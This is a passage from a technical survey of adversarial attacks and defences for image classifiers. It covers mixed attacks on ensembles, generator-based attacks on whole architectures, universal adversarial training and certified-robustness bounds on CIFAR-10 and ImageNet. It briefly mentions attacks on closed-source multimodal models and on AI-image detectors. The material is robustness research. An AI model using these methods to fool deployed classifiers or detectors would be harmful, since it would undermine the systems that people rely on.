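The proof can tolerate some error in the best responses. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, show for a wide range of problems that approximate best responses lead to an approximately optimal mixture. For example, if every response achieved at least 90% of the best payoff, the mixed attack would guarantee about 90% of λ after enough rounds. But nobody has proved such a ratio for gradient attacks on deep networks. The attacker can still measure the resulting mixture's guarantee exactly by running every network on every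 perturbation, but has no upper limit on how much better another attack could be.

### Experiments on digits and photographs

In the linear experiment, Perdomo and Singer trained five models to recognise the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2. They blanked out a random 75% of the pixels for each model, so the models would rely on different parts of the image. All five were more than 97% accurate. The attack had a Euclidean radius of 1.3, and the test used 100 images that every model labelled correctly.

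The second experiment used five undefended ImageNet networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG13, VGG19 and DenseNet161), 100 photographs and a radius of 0.8. Multiplicative weights ran for 30 rounds in both experiments. In the table, "mean" is the average accuracy of the five models in per cent. "Strongest" is the accuracy of the best model on each image, averaged over the images.

| Attack | Digits: mean | Digits: strongest | ImageNet: mean | ImageNet: strongest |
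|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack built for one model | 80 | 100 | 70.2 | 99 |
| Attack on the averaged ensemble | 31.4 | 55 | 26.2 | 55 |
| One perturbation, exact best response | 12 | 30 | – | – |
| One perturbation, approximate best response | – | – | 16.2 | 36 |
| Mixed attack, exact best responses | 13.4 | 16.8 | – | – |
| Mixed attack, approximate best responses | 34.6 | 52 | 15.1 | 24.2 |

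On the digits, mixing reduced the strongest model's accuracy from 30% to 16.8%. The 30% reflects the 30 images, out of 100, on which no single perturbation could fool all five models. On the other 70, one perturbation fooled all five, so mixing couldn't improve on it. The mixed attack therefore left the strongest model right about 56% of the time on the 30 difficult images.

Mean accuracy doesn't show this improvement, and is even slightly higher under the mixed attack. An exact best response to equal weights gives the lowest mean accuracy of any attack, so mixing cannot bring the mean below 12%. The mean is even more misleading for the attack built for one model, which fools that model but none of the other four. The mean falls to 80%, but a defender who picks any of those four makes no errors. On ImageNet, mixing lowered the mean by only about one point but lowered the strongest network's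 accuracy by twelve.

The 12% also limits how far the exact mixed attack can be from optimal. The strongest model is at least as accurate as the average model, so no attack could push its accuracy below 12%, and the mixed attack's 16.8% is within five points of the optimum. For five classifiers and 30 rounds, the theorem guarantees only that the shortfall is at most 46 points.

On the digits, the approximate method left the strongest model 52% accurate, hardly better than the attack on the averaged ensemble and far worse than a single exact best response. The condition of the convex substitute fails here, because Perdomo and Singer chose a radius at which some images have no perturbation that fools every model. On ImageNet, the approximate method clearly beat the other attacks, but there is no exact result to compare it with, so the best mixed attack on those five networks could leave the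 strongest one well below 24.2% accuracy.

### Why attacking the average fails

To attack an ensemble, Perdomo and Singer average the five models' scores and look for a perturbation that fools the averaged classifier. This can succeed while most of the models remain right. For example, if the correct label leads by 1 in four models and trails by 5 in the other, it trails by 0.2 on average, so the averaged classifier is wrong. For linear models, the averaged classifier also pushes the perturbation in a fixed direction, so a model that is already wrong still influences the search. With the reverse hinge loss, only the models that are still right influence it. On the digits, the ensemble attack needed a radius about 60% larger to match the exact mixed attack.

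Averaging the losses instead of the scores can also mislead an attacker. In the example with radius 1, the average cross-entropy is higher at (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither classifier, than at (1, 0), which fools one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that gradient attacks on the average loss can miss a successful perturbation in this way. Their attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most heavily weighted, and discards any step that makes the mixture more accurate. For binary linear classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them if such a perturbation exists.

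They used ARC on the kind of mixture that Pinot and colleagues had proposed, with CIFAR-10 and a radius of 8/255. For a mixture of two ResNet-20 networks, robust accuracy was 61.1% under the gradient attack but 40.7% under ARC, which is lower than the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained network. The same reversal occurred with all five architectures they tried, so the apparent benefit of these mixtures came from a weak attack.

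ARC has the opposite weakness. Because it works on one classifier at a time, it can miss a perturbation that fools several together. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues instead build up a pool of classifiers. At each step, their attack adds a classifier, uses the reverse hinge loss to search for a perturbation that fools the whole pool, and removes the new classifier if the search fails. In the example with radius 1, the attack fools A, can't fool A and B together, and keeps the perturbation for A. For linear classifiers with two labels, a thorough enough search ends with a pool that can't be enlarged, but it may not be the best pool. If A has weight 0.4, B and C have 0.3 each, and only B and C can be fooled together, an attack that starts with A fools a total weight of 0.4 instead of the possible 0.6.

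### Learned weights and fixed mixtures

Wang and colleagues alternate between one small step on the weights and one on the perturbation, and return a single perturbation. They tested this on four MNIST networks with a maximum-norm radius of 0.2. The attack fooled all four networks on 48.2% of images with equal weights and on 90.2% with learned weights. Two of the networks were still 41% and 35% accurate with equal weights, but only 7% and 6% accurate with learned weights. Mixing several perturbations could help on at most the remaining tenth of the images for these networks. The method has a weaker theoretical guarantee than multiplicative weights, because it is only guaranteed to reach a point that no small step improves.

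All these attacks concern one image at a time, but a deployed mixture has to use the same weights for every image. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how the defender should choose these weights for two classifiers. Suppose an attacker can fool A on 50% of images and B on 55%, and on 20% can fool either but not both at once. The defender should pick between A and B with a fair coin if this last share exceeds the difference between the first two, and otherwise always use the more robust classifier. Here the coin toss gives an error rate of (50 + 55 − 20)/2 = 42.5%, against 50% for A alone. No other weights ever do better than the better of these two options.

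If one perturbation fools both classifiers on another 20% of images, a defender who could choose new weights for each image would have an error rate of only 30%. The "strongest" accuracies in Perdomo and Singer's table are calculated as if the defender had this freedom, so they overstate the accuracy that any one deployed model or mixture would keep under attack.

If the attacker also chooses from a list, there is no need to search for best responses. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker picks a ready-made attack and builds it on either a defended or an undefended stand-in network, while the defender decides which kind to deploy. In one equilibrium, the defender uses the undefended network 11.7% of the time and the attacker uses the undefended stand-in 4.2% of the time. These frequencies are optimal only when the attacker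 is limited to the attacks on the list.

Most recent work on attacking several models at once adjusts the models' weights by rules of thumb. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes a progression from plain averages to methods that reduce conflicts between the models' gradients or learn the weights by trial and error. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) sets the weights by how well the gradients agree, while *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) alters the stand-in models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which attacks commercial systems that combine images and text, updates each image encoder's weight based on changes in how closely it matches the altered image to a target. These rules are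 designed to fool models outside the list and give no guarantee for the hardest model on it.

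## Training an attacker against a whole architecture

Multiplicative weights needs a weight for every classifier on the list, but an architecture with adjustable parameters includes infinitely many classifiers. Bose and colleagues replace the list with a single network from the class, which they keep retraining as the attack develops. A second network, the generator, makes the altered images. The design resembles a generative adversarial network, except that the first network has an ordinary classification task instead of trying to tell generated images from real ones.

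### A generator and a classifier

The generator g takes an image x, its correct label y and a random input z, and returns an altered image. The classifier f, which stands in for the whole class F, tries to recover y. With cross-entropy as the loss L, the game is

maximise over g: min over f in F of E[ L(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ]

where E averages over the images and over z.

The random input z makes the attack mixed. Without it, each image would get one fixed change, and the classifier could adapt to it. In the earlier example from Meunier and colleagues, randomising raised the guaranteed error rate from 1/2 to 3/4. The generator encodes the image as a list of features and uses them to compute a probability for each of ten categories. It draws one category at random, and a decoder turns the features, the category and the label into a perturbation. Bose and colleagues suggest that the category may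 act as a target label. Training can't compute a slope through a random draw, so they use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the draw with a smooth approximation.

The output layer keeps every change within the attack radius. For a pixel value x, the decoder produces a number t between 0 and 1, and the altered value is

x + ε(t − x)

Since x and t both lie between 0 and 1, the change never exceeds ε and the result is always a valid pixel value. But the formula also excludes some allowed changes. For example, a pixel at 0.5 can move by only ε/2 in either direction, so the generator may be unable to produce the best attack, however well it trains.

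On each batch, the generator updates until it fools the classifier or has taken 20 steps. Then the classifier updates.

### Narrowing the class to plausible targets

To steer the classifier towards networks that people might actually deploy, Bose and colleagues add its loss on unaltered reference images to the payoff:

E[ L(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ] + λ E_ref[ L(f(x), y) ]

The generator can't affect the second term, which penalizes the classifier for loss on the reference images. Suppose an attack guarantees that the sum of the two terms is at least V for every network in the class. Then a network with an average loss of c on the reference images has a loss of at least V − λc on the altered ones. With V = 2 and λ = 1, this lower bound is 1.9 for an accurate network with c = 0.1, but only 0.5 for a poor one with c = 1.5.

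Bose and colleagues found that the most effective attacks required a nonzero λ. They also got consistently stronger attacks by giving the classifier some adversarial training, and suggest that a robust classifier gives the generator more useful gradients. This training departs from the game as written, because the classifier is no longer trained to be the best response to the generator.

### F-entropy

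For a fixed generator, the inner minimum is the lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier in F can reach on the altered data. Bose and colleagues call this the F-entropy of the data, and the best attack maximises it. With the extra term, the generator maximises (1 + λ) times the F-entropy of a mixture in which a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the images are altered and the rest are reference images.

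F-entropy never rises as the class grows, because the minimum is taken over more classifiers. For example, if a quarter of the inputs are positives at −1, a quarter are positives at 1, and half are negatives at 0, the best linear score wx + b gives every input even odds, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the score may also include x², the classifier can separate the labels and its loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero. For the class of all classifiers, F-entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the altered input.

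Bose and colleagues compared linear classifiers with polynomials of degree 3 and 5 on the two interlocking crescents mentioned earlier, with each class containing the one before. They alternated between solving for the best classifier and searching a grid around every point for the best attack. F-entropy fell as the class grew. An attacker who assumes too small a class will therefore overestimate how well the attack works, while assuming too large a class means preparing for classifiers that the target can't implement.

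### Attacks on unseen networks

The experiments used a maximum-norm radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03125, or about 8/255, for CIFAR-10. The baselines were four gradient attacks that work on one image at a time. The strongest was usually DI-Attack, which applies random transformations to the image while computing gradients.

In the first setting, the attacker knows the target's architecture but not its training data. Bose and colleagues trained networks on different random splits of each dataset, with 10,000 images per split. They built each attack with one network and tested it on the others. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the generator succeeded on 87.0% of images, DI-Attack on 84.0%, and the next best baseline on 60.5%. On MNIST, the generator and DI-Attack both reached 89.5%. When the attackers had the target's full training data, the generator fell behind DI-Attack on CIFAR-10, reaching 98.5%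 while DI-Attack and one other baseline reached 99.9%.

In the second setting, the attacker has the training data but doesn't know the architecture. The table gives the average error rate, in per cent, over targets of five architectures, including the stand-in's own. Without an attack, the targets' error rates were between 7% and 13%.

| Stand-in architecture | DI-Attack | Generator |
|---|---|---|
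| ResNet-18 | 82.9 | 90.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.2 | 92.4 |
| VGG-16 | 62.7 | 92.5 |
| Wide ResNet, first version | 87.9 | 77.5 |
| Wide ResNet, later version | 87.9 | 88.7 |

The first three rows support the paper's claim of a large improvement. The Wide ResNet results, in its appendix, are much less favourable. The first version fooled VGG-16 networks on only 40.8% of images, against 69.1% for the best baseline. The later version raised this to 86.2%, but its success rate on Wide ResNets themselves fell from 98.5% to 81.1%. A target of another architecture lies outside the class that the generator trained against, so results on such targets measure ordinary transfer and do not test the guarantee.

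The third setting uses robustly trained targets. Four were CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial samples built with other networks. The generator raised their error rates to between 41.4% and 52.2%, higher than the best baseline did in every case. The public network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacks against itself was much harder to fool. Its error rate was 12.9% without an attack, 17.2% under the best baseline and 21.6% under the generator, whereas a white-box attack can push the error rate of a network trained this way above 54%. Bose and colleagues had the resources for only one robust target per architecture, so they can't say how much these figures would vary from one trained network to another.

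If the class includes the network by Mądry and colleagues, the attack can't guarantee an error rate above 21.6%, even if it fools nearly every ordinarily trained member.

### What the theorem leaves out

The minimax theorem behind the method assumes a convex class of classifiers, but networks of a fixed architecture don't form a convex class. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can use any random rule within the radius, whereas the trained generator is a fixed network that chooses among at most ten changes per image.

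The theorem also does not show that training will find an equilibrium. Bose and colleagues point out that an equilibrium is a stationary point of gradient training, but they leave convergence for neural networks as an open question. Training can fail to converge even in a very simple game. Suppose the attacker chooses a number a and the defender a number d, with payoff ad, so that the equilibrium is a = d = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, a becomes a + ηd and d becomes d − ηa. The squared distance from the equilibrium, a² + d², grows by a factor of 1 + η² at each step, so the players spiral outwards.

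Bose and colleagues trained with ExtraAdam, an optimiser based on the extragradient method. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the point they reach, and then use those gradients to take the real step from where they started. In the same game, the factor becomes 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 whenever η is. With η = 0.1, a hundred ordinary steps multiply the squared distance by about 2.7, while a hundred extragradient steps multiply it by about 0.37. The payoff between two deep networks is far more complicated than ad, so this is a reason to prefer the method but doesn't prove that it works there.

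Bose and colleagues tested only on small images, and named larger datasets such as ImageNet as a major challenge.

### Later generators

Most later work reached ImageNet by training the generator against a fixed stand-in network instead of a classifier that adapts to the attack. This removes the risk of spiralling, but the results no longer support any claim about a whole class of classifiers. *AIM* (2025) trains a generator in this way and gives it a second image to guide the attack towards a chosen label. *Dual-Flow* (2025) handles many target labels with one model. On the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, it had a clearly higher average success rate against unseen networks than the best earlier method of its kind.

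*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compares seven generator-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, at a radius of 16/255. The best, LTP, trains its generator to push a network's internal features for the altered image away from those for the original. Its success rate averaged 75.1% over 13 targets. But against an adversarially trained target, all seven attacks scored between 38.4% and 45.7%, while an attack that takes a single gradient step scored 40.0%. DRA, which has no generator, averaged 86.4% and scored 70.8% on the adversarially trained target. It fine-tunes the stand-in network so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images. This fits the observation by Bose and colleagues about robust classifiers, and suggests that the choice of stand-in deserves at least as much effort as the generator.

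For each image, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of an existing generative model, the compact codes that the model decodes into pictures, instead of training a new generator. With ResNet-50 as the stand-in, it fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images, 21.8 percentage points more than the best competing attack.

A trained generator is also fast, because each new input needs only one pass through the network. *GENADA* (2026) uses one for this reason to attack time-series classifiers, as do Liu and colleagues, whose generator alters training images and can also process images added to the training set later. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) trains a reusable attack against AI-image detectors. The attack learns from the output of one image generator and often works on images from others. It is universal across image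 sources, but it is tested on the same detector it was trained against.

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the attacker and the defender, but its aim is a robust classifier and the defender moves first. The attacker has no fixed radius and instead incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance it moves each input. The paper proves that the best attack produces its altered data with the smallest possible total squared distance. Suppose an attack moves two inputs with the same label from 0 to 1.2 and from 1 to 0.1, for a total squared distance of 2.25. Moving 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 1.2 produces the same altered data with a total of 0.05. Separate gradient searches with small enough steps never cross like this on a line, but they can in two or more dimensions.

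One of their remedies is an attack network whose output is always the gradient of a convex function, which rules out such waste. It gave the strongest overall robustness among the methods they compared, on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks. The argument depends on the penalty, however, because under a fixed radius the attacker gains nothing from a shorter move.

### Why replying to the latest opponent can cycle

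A defender can use a similar approach to make a network resist universal perturbations. The obvious procedure alternates between finding a perturbation and training the network against it, but this can cycle without making progress.

Suppose positive points lie at 1 and negative points at −1, and the attacker may shift all of them together by up to 0.6. The defender puts a threshold midway between the nearest points of the two classes. A threshold at 0 classifies every point correctly under every allowed shift. The table compares a defender who trains only on the latest shift with one who trains on the original data and every shift so far. In each round, the defender sets the threshold, and the attacker then picks the most harmful shift.

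| Round | Latest shift only: threshold | Attacker's shift | Error rate | All shifts: threshold | Attacker's shift | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 (a tie) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 (a tie) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1/2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The first defender always prepares for a shift the attacker has just abandoned, and does worse than if it had never retrained. The second reaches the right threshold in round 3.

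Balcan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can cycle when each image may get its own perturbation, and they also saw the effect on real data. They trained a linear classifier to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart at a radius of 64/255. After ten rounds of taking turns, its robust accuracy was about 20%, against about 80% when the worst-case perturbation was part of the training loss. The gap depended on how many gradient steps the defender took each round. With one step, the two methods did about equally well. With two, the turn-taking method's robust accuracy was about 10 points lower than with one, and with three it was almost 20 points lower. Taking fewer steps is safer here because a classifier that changes only a little each round keeps some of what it learned from earlier attacks.

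*UniGame* (2025) reports similar behaviour in a much larger system. It trains a small attacking module against a model that both interprets and generates images, and the module and the model took turns dominating the training. When the attacker trained for too long without a break, its success rate reached its ceiling before the model could adapt, and oscillations followed. Shorter turns and a higher learning rate for the attacker kept the training stable.

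### Fictitious play

Pérolat and colleagues train networks against universal perturbations with fictitious play, in which each player replies to the other's whole history. Let f₀ be the initial network and v₀ = 0, and write φ(v, f) for the average loss of f when the attacker adds v to every image. In round n:

- the attacker chooses the vₙ that maximises (1/n) Σ φ(v, fᵢ) over all earlier networks f₀, …, fₙ₋₁
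- the defender chooses the fₙ that minimises (1/n) Σ φ(vᵢ, f) over all earlier perturbations v₀, …, vₙ₋₁

At the end, the defender picks one of the stored networks at random for each prediction. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the players' average choices approach an equilibrium.

Storing every perturbation takes little memory, since each is the size of one image, but storing every network takes a lot. So Pérolat and colleagues keep a single network and train it on the average of the losses that the stored networks would have minimised. This average gives more weight to older data. In round 4, the unaltered images have about 62% of the weight, and the first three perturbations have 22%, 12% and 5%. The heavy weight on unaltered images probably helps accuracy, but the network is slow to adapt to new attacks. A single network also can't reproduce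 a random choice among several networks, so Robinson's theorem doesn't cover the method they ran.

Each round on CIFAR-10 took 10,000 training steps on batches of 256 images, then 20,000 steps on batches of 100 to find the next perturbation, so the search processed nearly 80% as many images as the training. Pérolat and colleagues give their results only as curves. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 16/255, fictitious play was slightly less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary training and more accurate than standard adversarial training. It also resisted new universal perturbations best, while standard adversarial training gave no protection. On CIFAR-100, at 8/255, its accuracy under attack almost matched its accuracy on unaltered images. The method also improved resistance to adversarial patches, which cover a circular part of the image, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

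Pérolat and colleagues didn't try adversarial training with universal perturbations as a comparison, because computing a new perturbation for every batch would take far too long.

### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, avoid that cost by never starting the perturbation afresh. They keep one vector v throughout training and improve it a little with each batch:

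1. Add v to every image in the batch and take one training step on the network's parameters.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to v.
3. Move every entry of v by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and cut it back to the range from −ε to ε.

The step size equals the radius, so if v starts at zero, each of its entries is always −ε, 0 or ε. Each batch needs two gradient computations, so the method takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. A faster version gets both gradients from the same computation and updates the network and v together, which adds almost no computation to ordinary training.

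The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The cost is relative to ordinary training.

| Training | Cost | Unaltered images | Universal perturbation | Twenty-step attack on each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| One-step attacks on each image | about 2 | 91.4 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Seven-step attacks on each image | about 8 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 45.8 |
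| Universal | 2 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 |
| Universal, low-cost | about 1 | 93.5 | 86.1 | – |

Universal training gives the best protection against universal perturbations with a quarter of the computation of seven-step training, and it loses much less accuracy on unaltered images. But an attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each image still fools the network more than 80% of the time.

The method also scales to ImageNet. At radius 10/255, a universal perturbation cut the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet from 56.4% to 3.9%. After universal training, the network scored 49.5% on unaltered images and 42.0% under attack. With the low-cost version of the training, it scored 48.4% and 28.3%. A ResNet-101 kept 74.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training. These figures depend on how well gradient ascent searches for the perturbation, and it can miss much stronger ones.

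This defender replies only to the latest perturbation, yet the training worked, probably because each reply is a single small step, as the digit experiment by Balcan and colleagues suggests. Standard adversarial training also worked well here at a radius of 8/255, but Pérolat and colleagues found it useless at 16/255, so its value against universal perturbations seems to depend heavily on the radius. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) takes a middle course by training on perturbations that several images share. Giving each group of images its own vector can only help the attacker, so the training loss is an upper bound on the loss from a single universal vector. The paper reports high robustness with a smaller drop in accuracy than standard adversarial training.

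Universally trained networks were also good substitutes for building attacks on other networks. Shafahi and colleagues built ordinary per-image attacks on several networks and tested them on the others. Attacks built on the universally trained network cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 22.0%, compared with 77.4% for attacks built on the network with seven-step adversarial training.

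## Measuring how close an attack comes to the best

A new class-wide attack can beat every earlier attack and still be far from the best possible one. To measure the gap, an evaluator compares the error rate that the attack guarantees on the class with the highest error rate that any attack could guarantee. For classes of deep networks, nobody can compute either number exactly, so the evaluator must use bounds.

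### Four bounds

Let m(a) be the lowest error rate that attack a causes on any classifier in the class F. Let V, the value of the game, be the highest m(a) that any attack can reach, including attacks that choose perturbations at random. Both m(a) and V have a lower and an upper bound.

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| **m(a), the attack's guarantee** | the errors that a forces on every possible classifier | the error rate of any one classifier in F on the inputs that a alters |
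| **V, the best possible guarantee** | the unavoidable error over all classifiers | the proven worst-case error rate of any one classifier in F |

The upper bound on V needs only one well-understood classifier. If f belongs to F and has an error rate of at most u under every allowed attack, then for any attack a

m(a) ≤ φ(a, f) ≤ u

and so V ≤ u. The lower bound is the unavoidable error described earlier, which, as Dai and colleagues note, also applies to every smaller class.

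The claim that attack a comes within δ of the best attack is true if the upper bound on V exceeds the lower bound on m(a) by at most δ. It is false if the lower bound on V exceeds the upper bound on m(a) by more than δ. Otherwise, the bounds do not settle the claim. All four bounds must refer to the same class, inputs, radius and payoff.

For example, let negatives lie at 0, 1 and 2 and positives at 3, 4 and 5, with an attack radius of 0.6. The class contains the rules that predict "positive" above some threshold. With the threshold at 2, an attacker can push only the negative at 2 across, so V is at most 1/6. Attack A moves the inputs at 2 and 3 to 2.5, where every classifier gets one of them wrong. It guarantees an error rate of 1/6 and is therefore optimal. Attack B adds 0.6 to every input. A threshold at 3 then labels every input correctly, so B's guaranteed error rate is 0, which is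 1/6 below the optimum. Against a fixed threshold at 2.5, each attack causes exactly one error, so testing on that classifier alone would not show the difference between them.

### How to prove that a network resists every attack

An attack can show that a network makes at least a certain number of errors, but the upper bound on V needs proof of a maximum number. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that attacks bound a network's worst-case loss from below and programs called verifiers bound it from above. A network's certified accuracy is the share of images on which a verifier proves that every allowed change leaves the label correct.

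The cheapest verifier, interval bound propagation, carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Suppose the input is 1 and the radius 0.5, and the lead of the correct label is

z = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) − 0.25

As x runs from 0.5 to 1.5, the first term lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5. Combining the smallest first term with the largest second term gives z ≥ 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.25, which is too low to prove the label safe. Those two values can't occur at the same x, and the true minimum is 0.25. A stronger verifier splits the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. The same arithmetic then gives z ≥ 0.25 on each half, which proves the label safe. Large networks have many units to split on, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of units.

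Other networks are built so that the proof is easy. In SortNet, no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. At radius 8/255, a prediction is therefore safe if its score leads by more than 16/255, and checking this takes one pass through the network. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reported that SortNet achieved 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 3 to 6 points higher than most verifier-based training.

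*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) then raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78% by training it on a mixture of 30% real and 70% generated images. That still seems to be the highest proven figure for CIFAR-10 at this radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, June 2026) includes no higher figure in its comparison, and its own record for ordinary ReLU networks is 35.84%.

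### A bracket for CIFAR-10

The proven figures give upper bounds on V at radius 8/255. If the class contains the SortNet of Altstidl and colleagues, no attack can guarantee an error rate above 100 − 41.78 = 58.22% on the test images. For the seven-layer convolutional architecture used by Melis and colleagues, the bound is 64.16%. Even an architecture with no useful certificate has a bound of 90%, because setting the last layer's weights to zero gives a network that always predicts the same label, which is correct for a tenth of the images under any attack.

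The floor is zero in each case. Yang and colleagues found that training images with different labels are too far apart to meet at this radius. They also found that each test image is at least 0.220 from the nearest training image with another label, while two images can meet only if they are within 16/255, or about 0.063, of each other. They didn't compare the test images with one another, but zero is still a valid floor because an error rate can't be negative.

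So for a class that contains this SortNet, 0 ≤ V ≤ 58.22%. This range is wide, but it rules out any attack said to guarantee 60% errors on such a class. It doesn't rule out a guarantee of 50%, but no known argument gives any attack a positive guarantee here, because without collisions the forced errors are zero.

The SortNet labels only 54.75% of unaltered images correctly, so 45.25 points of the 58.22% ceiling on its error rate are errors it makes without any attack. An attacker can add at most 12.97 points.

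In the game on a fixed sample, the defender may pick any member of the class, including one that has memorised the test images. Altstidl and colleagues never trained on those images, so their figure of 58.22% may be far above the true V for a large class. The figure is more informative about the game on the whole distribution, where it is an estimate from 10,000 images with a margin of sampling error of about one point. In that game, however, we can no longer infer the unavoidable error from the sample's zero floor.

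### An estimate for new images

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to supply the missing lower bound on error. They estimated the distribution of CIFAR-10 images and concluded that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% at radius 2/255. If that were right, the unavoidable error would be 32.51% at that radius and at least as much at the usual radius of 8/255.

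The formula behind this number is not a valid bound, because it in effect lets the attacker move each input twice. It spreads each input evenly over its allowed region, then counts as lost every spread-out input within one more radius of the other class. With negatives at 0, positives at 1 and a radius of 0.4, the spread-out negatives fill the range from −0.4 to 0.4 and the positives fill the range from 0.6 to 1.4. The formula counts everything between 0.2 and 0.8 as lost, a quarter of the total, although a threshold at 0.5 labels every input correctly under every attack.

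Measured results also make the number implausible. One of the adversarially trained networks of Melis and colleagues keeps 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, nearly five points above the supposed limit. The counterexample refutes the limit, but this result alone does not, because attacks can overstate robustness. Zhang and Sun are right that some photographs have uncertain labels, which would make the floor positive, but nobody has yet shown how high it is.

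### Measured robustness beside the bracket

The best measured figures are much better than the best proven ones. The top network on RobustBench, a WideResNet-94-16, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. If AutoAttack found nearly all of the network's errors, the ceiling for that architecture would drop from 90% to about 26%.

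| Class containing | Proven ceiling on V (% error) | Ceiling suggested by attacks (% error) |
|---|---|---|
| SortNet of Altstidl and colleagues | 58.22 | – |
| Seven-layer networks of Melis and colleagues | 64.16 | 58.01 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 90 | 26.29 |

The estimates in the last column may be too low, because a stronger attack could find more errors. The second entry on the leaderboard is an example. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the top network, and AutoAttack put its robust accuracy at 75.28%, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. RobustBench records the same reversal on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where the adapted attack lowered robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.67% for the network without MeanSparse.

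How far measured robust accuracy can be from the true value depends on the network. Melis and colleagues used an adversarially trained "teacher" to help train their certified network. The teacher's accuracy was 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, so the teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from almost zero to 41.99%. For the certified network, the attack gave 36.69% and the verifier 35.84%, so the true value lies between those figures. The certified network is therefore more suitable for an evaluator who wants a tight upper bound on robust accuracy, though it is probably the less robust of the two.

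Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained the top network, also estimated how much further training could improve robustness in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They fitted curves to the results of networks that varied in size and in the amount and quality of generated training data. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. In a small study, people also classified no more than about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly a tenth no longer looked like their original label.

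The curves describe one way of training, and people are only one kind of classifier, so this doesn't show that an error of 10% is unavoidable. The human study does raise a doubt about the payoff, because some of the "errors" counted for the attacker at 8/255 may be reasonable answers to a changed picture.

### Retraining on the attack

A common check is to train a new network on the altered images. If a member of the class then labels 95% of them correctly, the attack guarantees an error rate of at most 5%, which is a useful upper bound on m(a). This does not bound V from above, because a different attack may fool that same network on most images. It also does not prove that the attack is poor, because where V is zero, even an attack that never fools the retrained network is as good as any other.

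The new network must belong to the class, which includes meeting any bound on its weights. If the attack is random, the evaluator should train the network on some draws and test it on fresh ones, because otherwise it may learn only the particular perturbations it has seen. In the game on a fixed sample, the relevant error is on the altered images of that sample, even if the network has memorised them, while in the game on a distribution it is on new altered images.

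Failure to train a resistant network is even weaker evidence of how much error an attack guarantees. Dai and colleagues trained a large network to tell aeroplanes, birds and ships apart under attack, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. At a Euclidean radius where the unavoidable error was near zero, they could not get the error much below 60%, when guessing would give 67%. Larger architectures helped a little at small radii and not at all at larger ones. The experiment can't show whether the architecture or the training was at fault. An evaluator who saw only the 60% might easily have mistaken it for the error the attack guarantees.

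An attack's success on a robust network also doesn't determine V. If an attack causes a 25% error rate on the top RobustBench network, that network's worst-case error is at least 25%. But V may be higher, because a stronger attack may exist, or lower, because another member of the class may resist better.

### Testing on unseen networks

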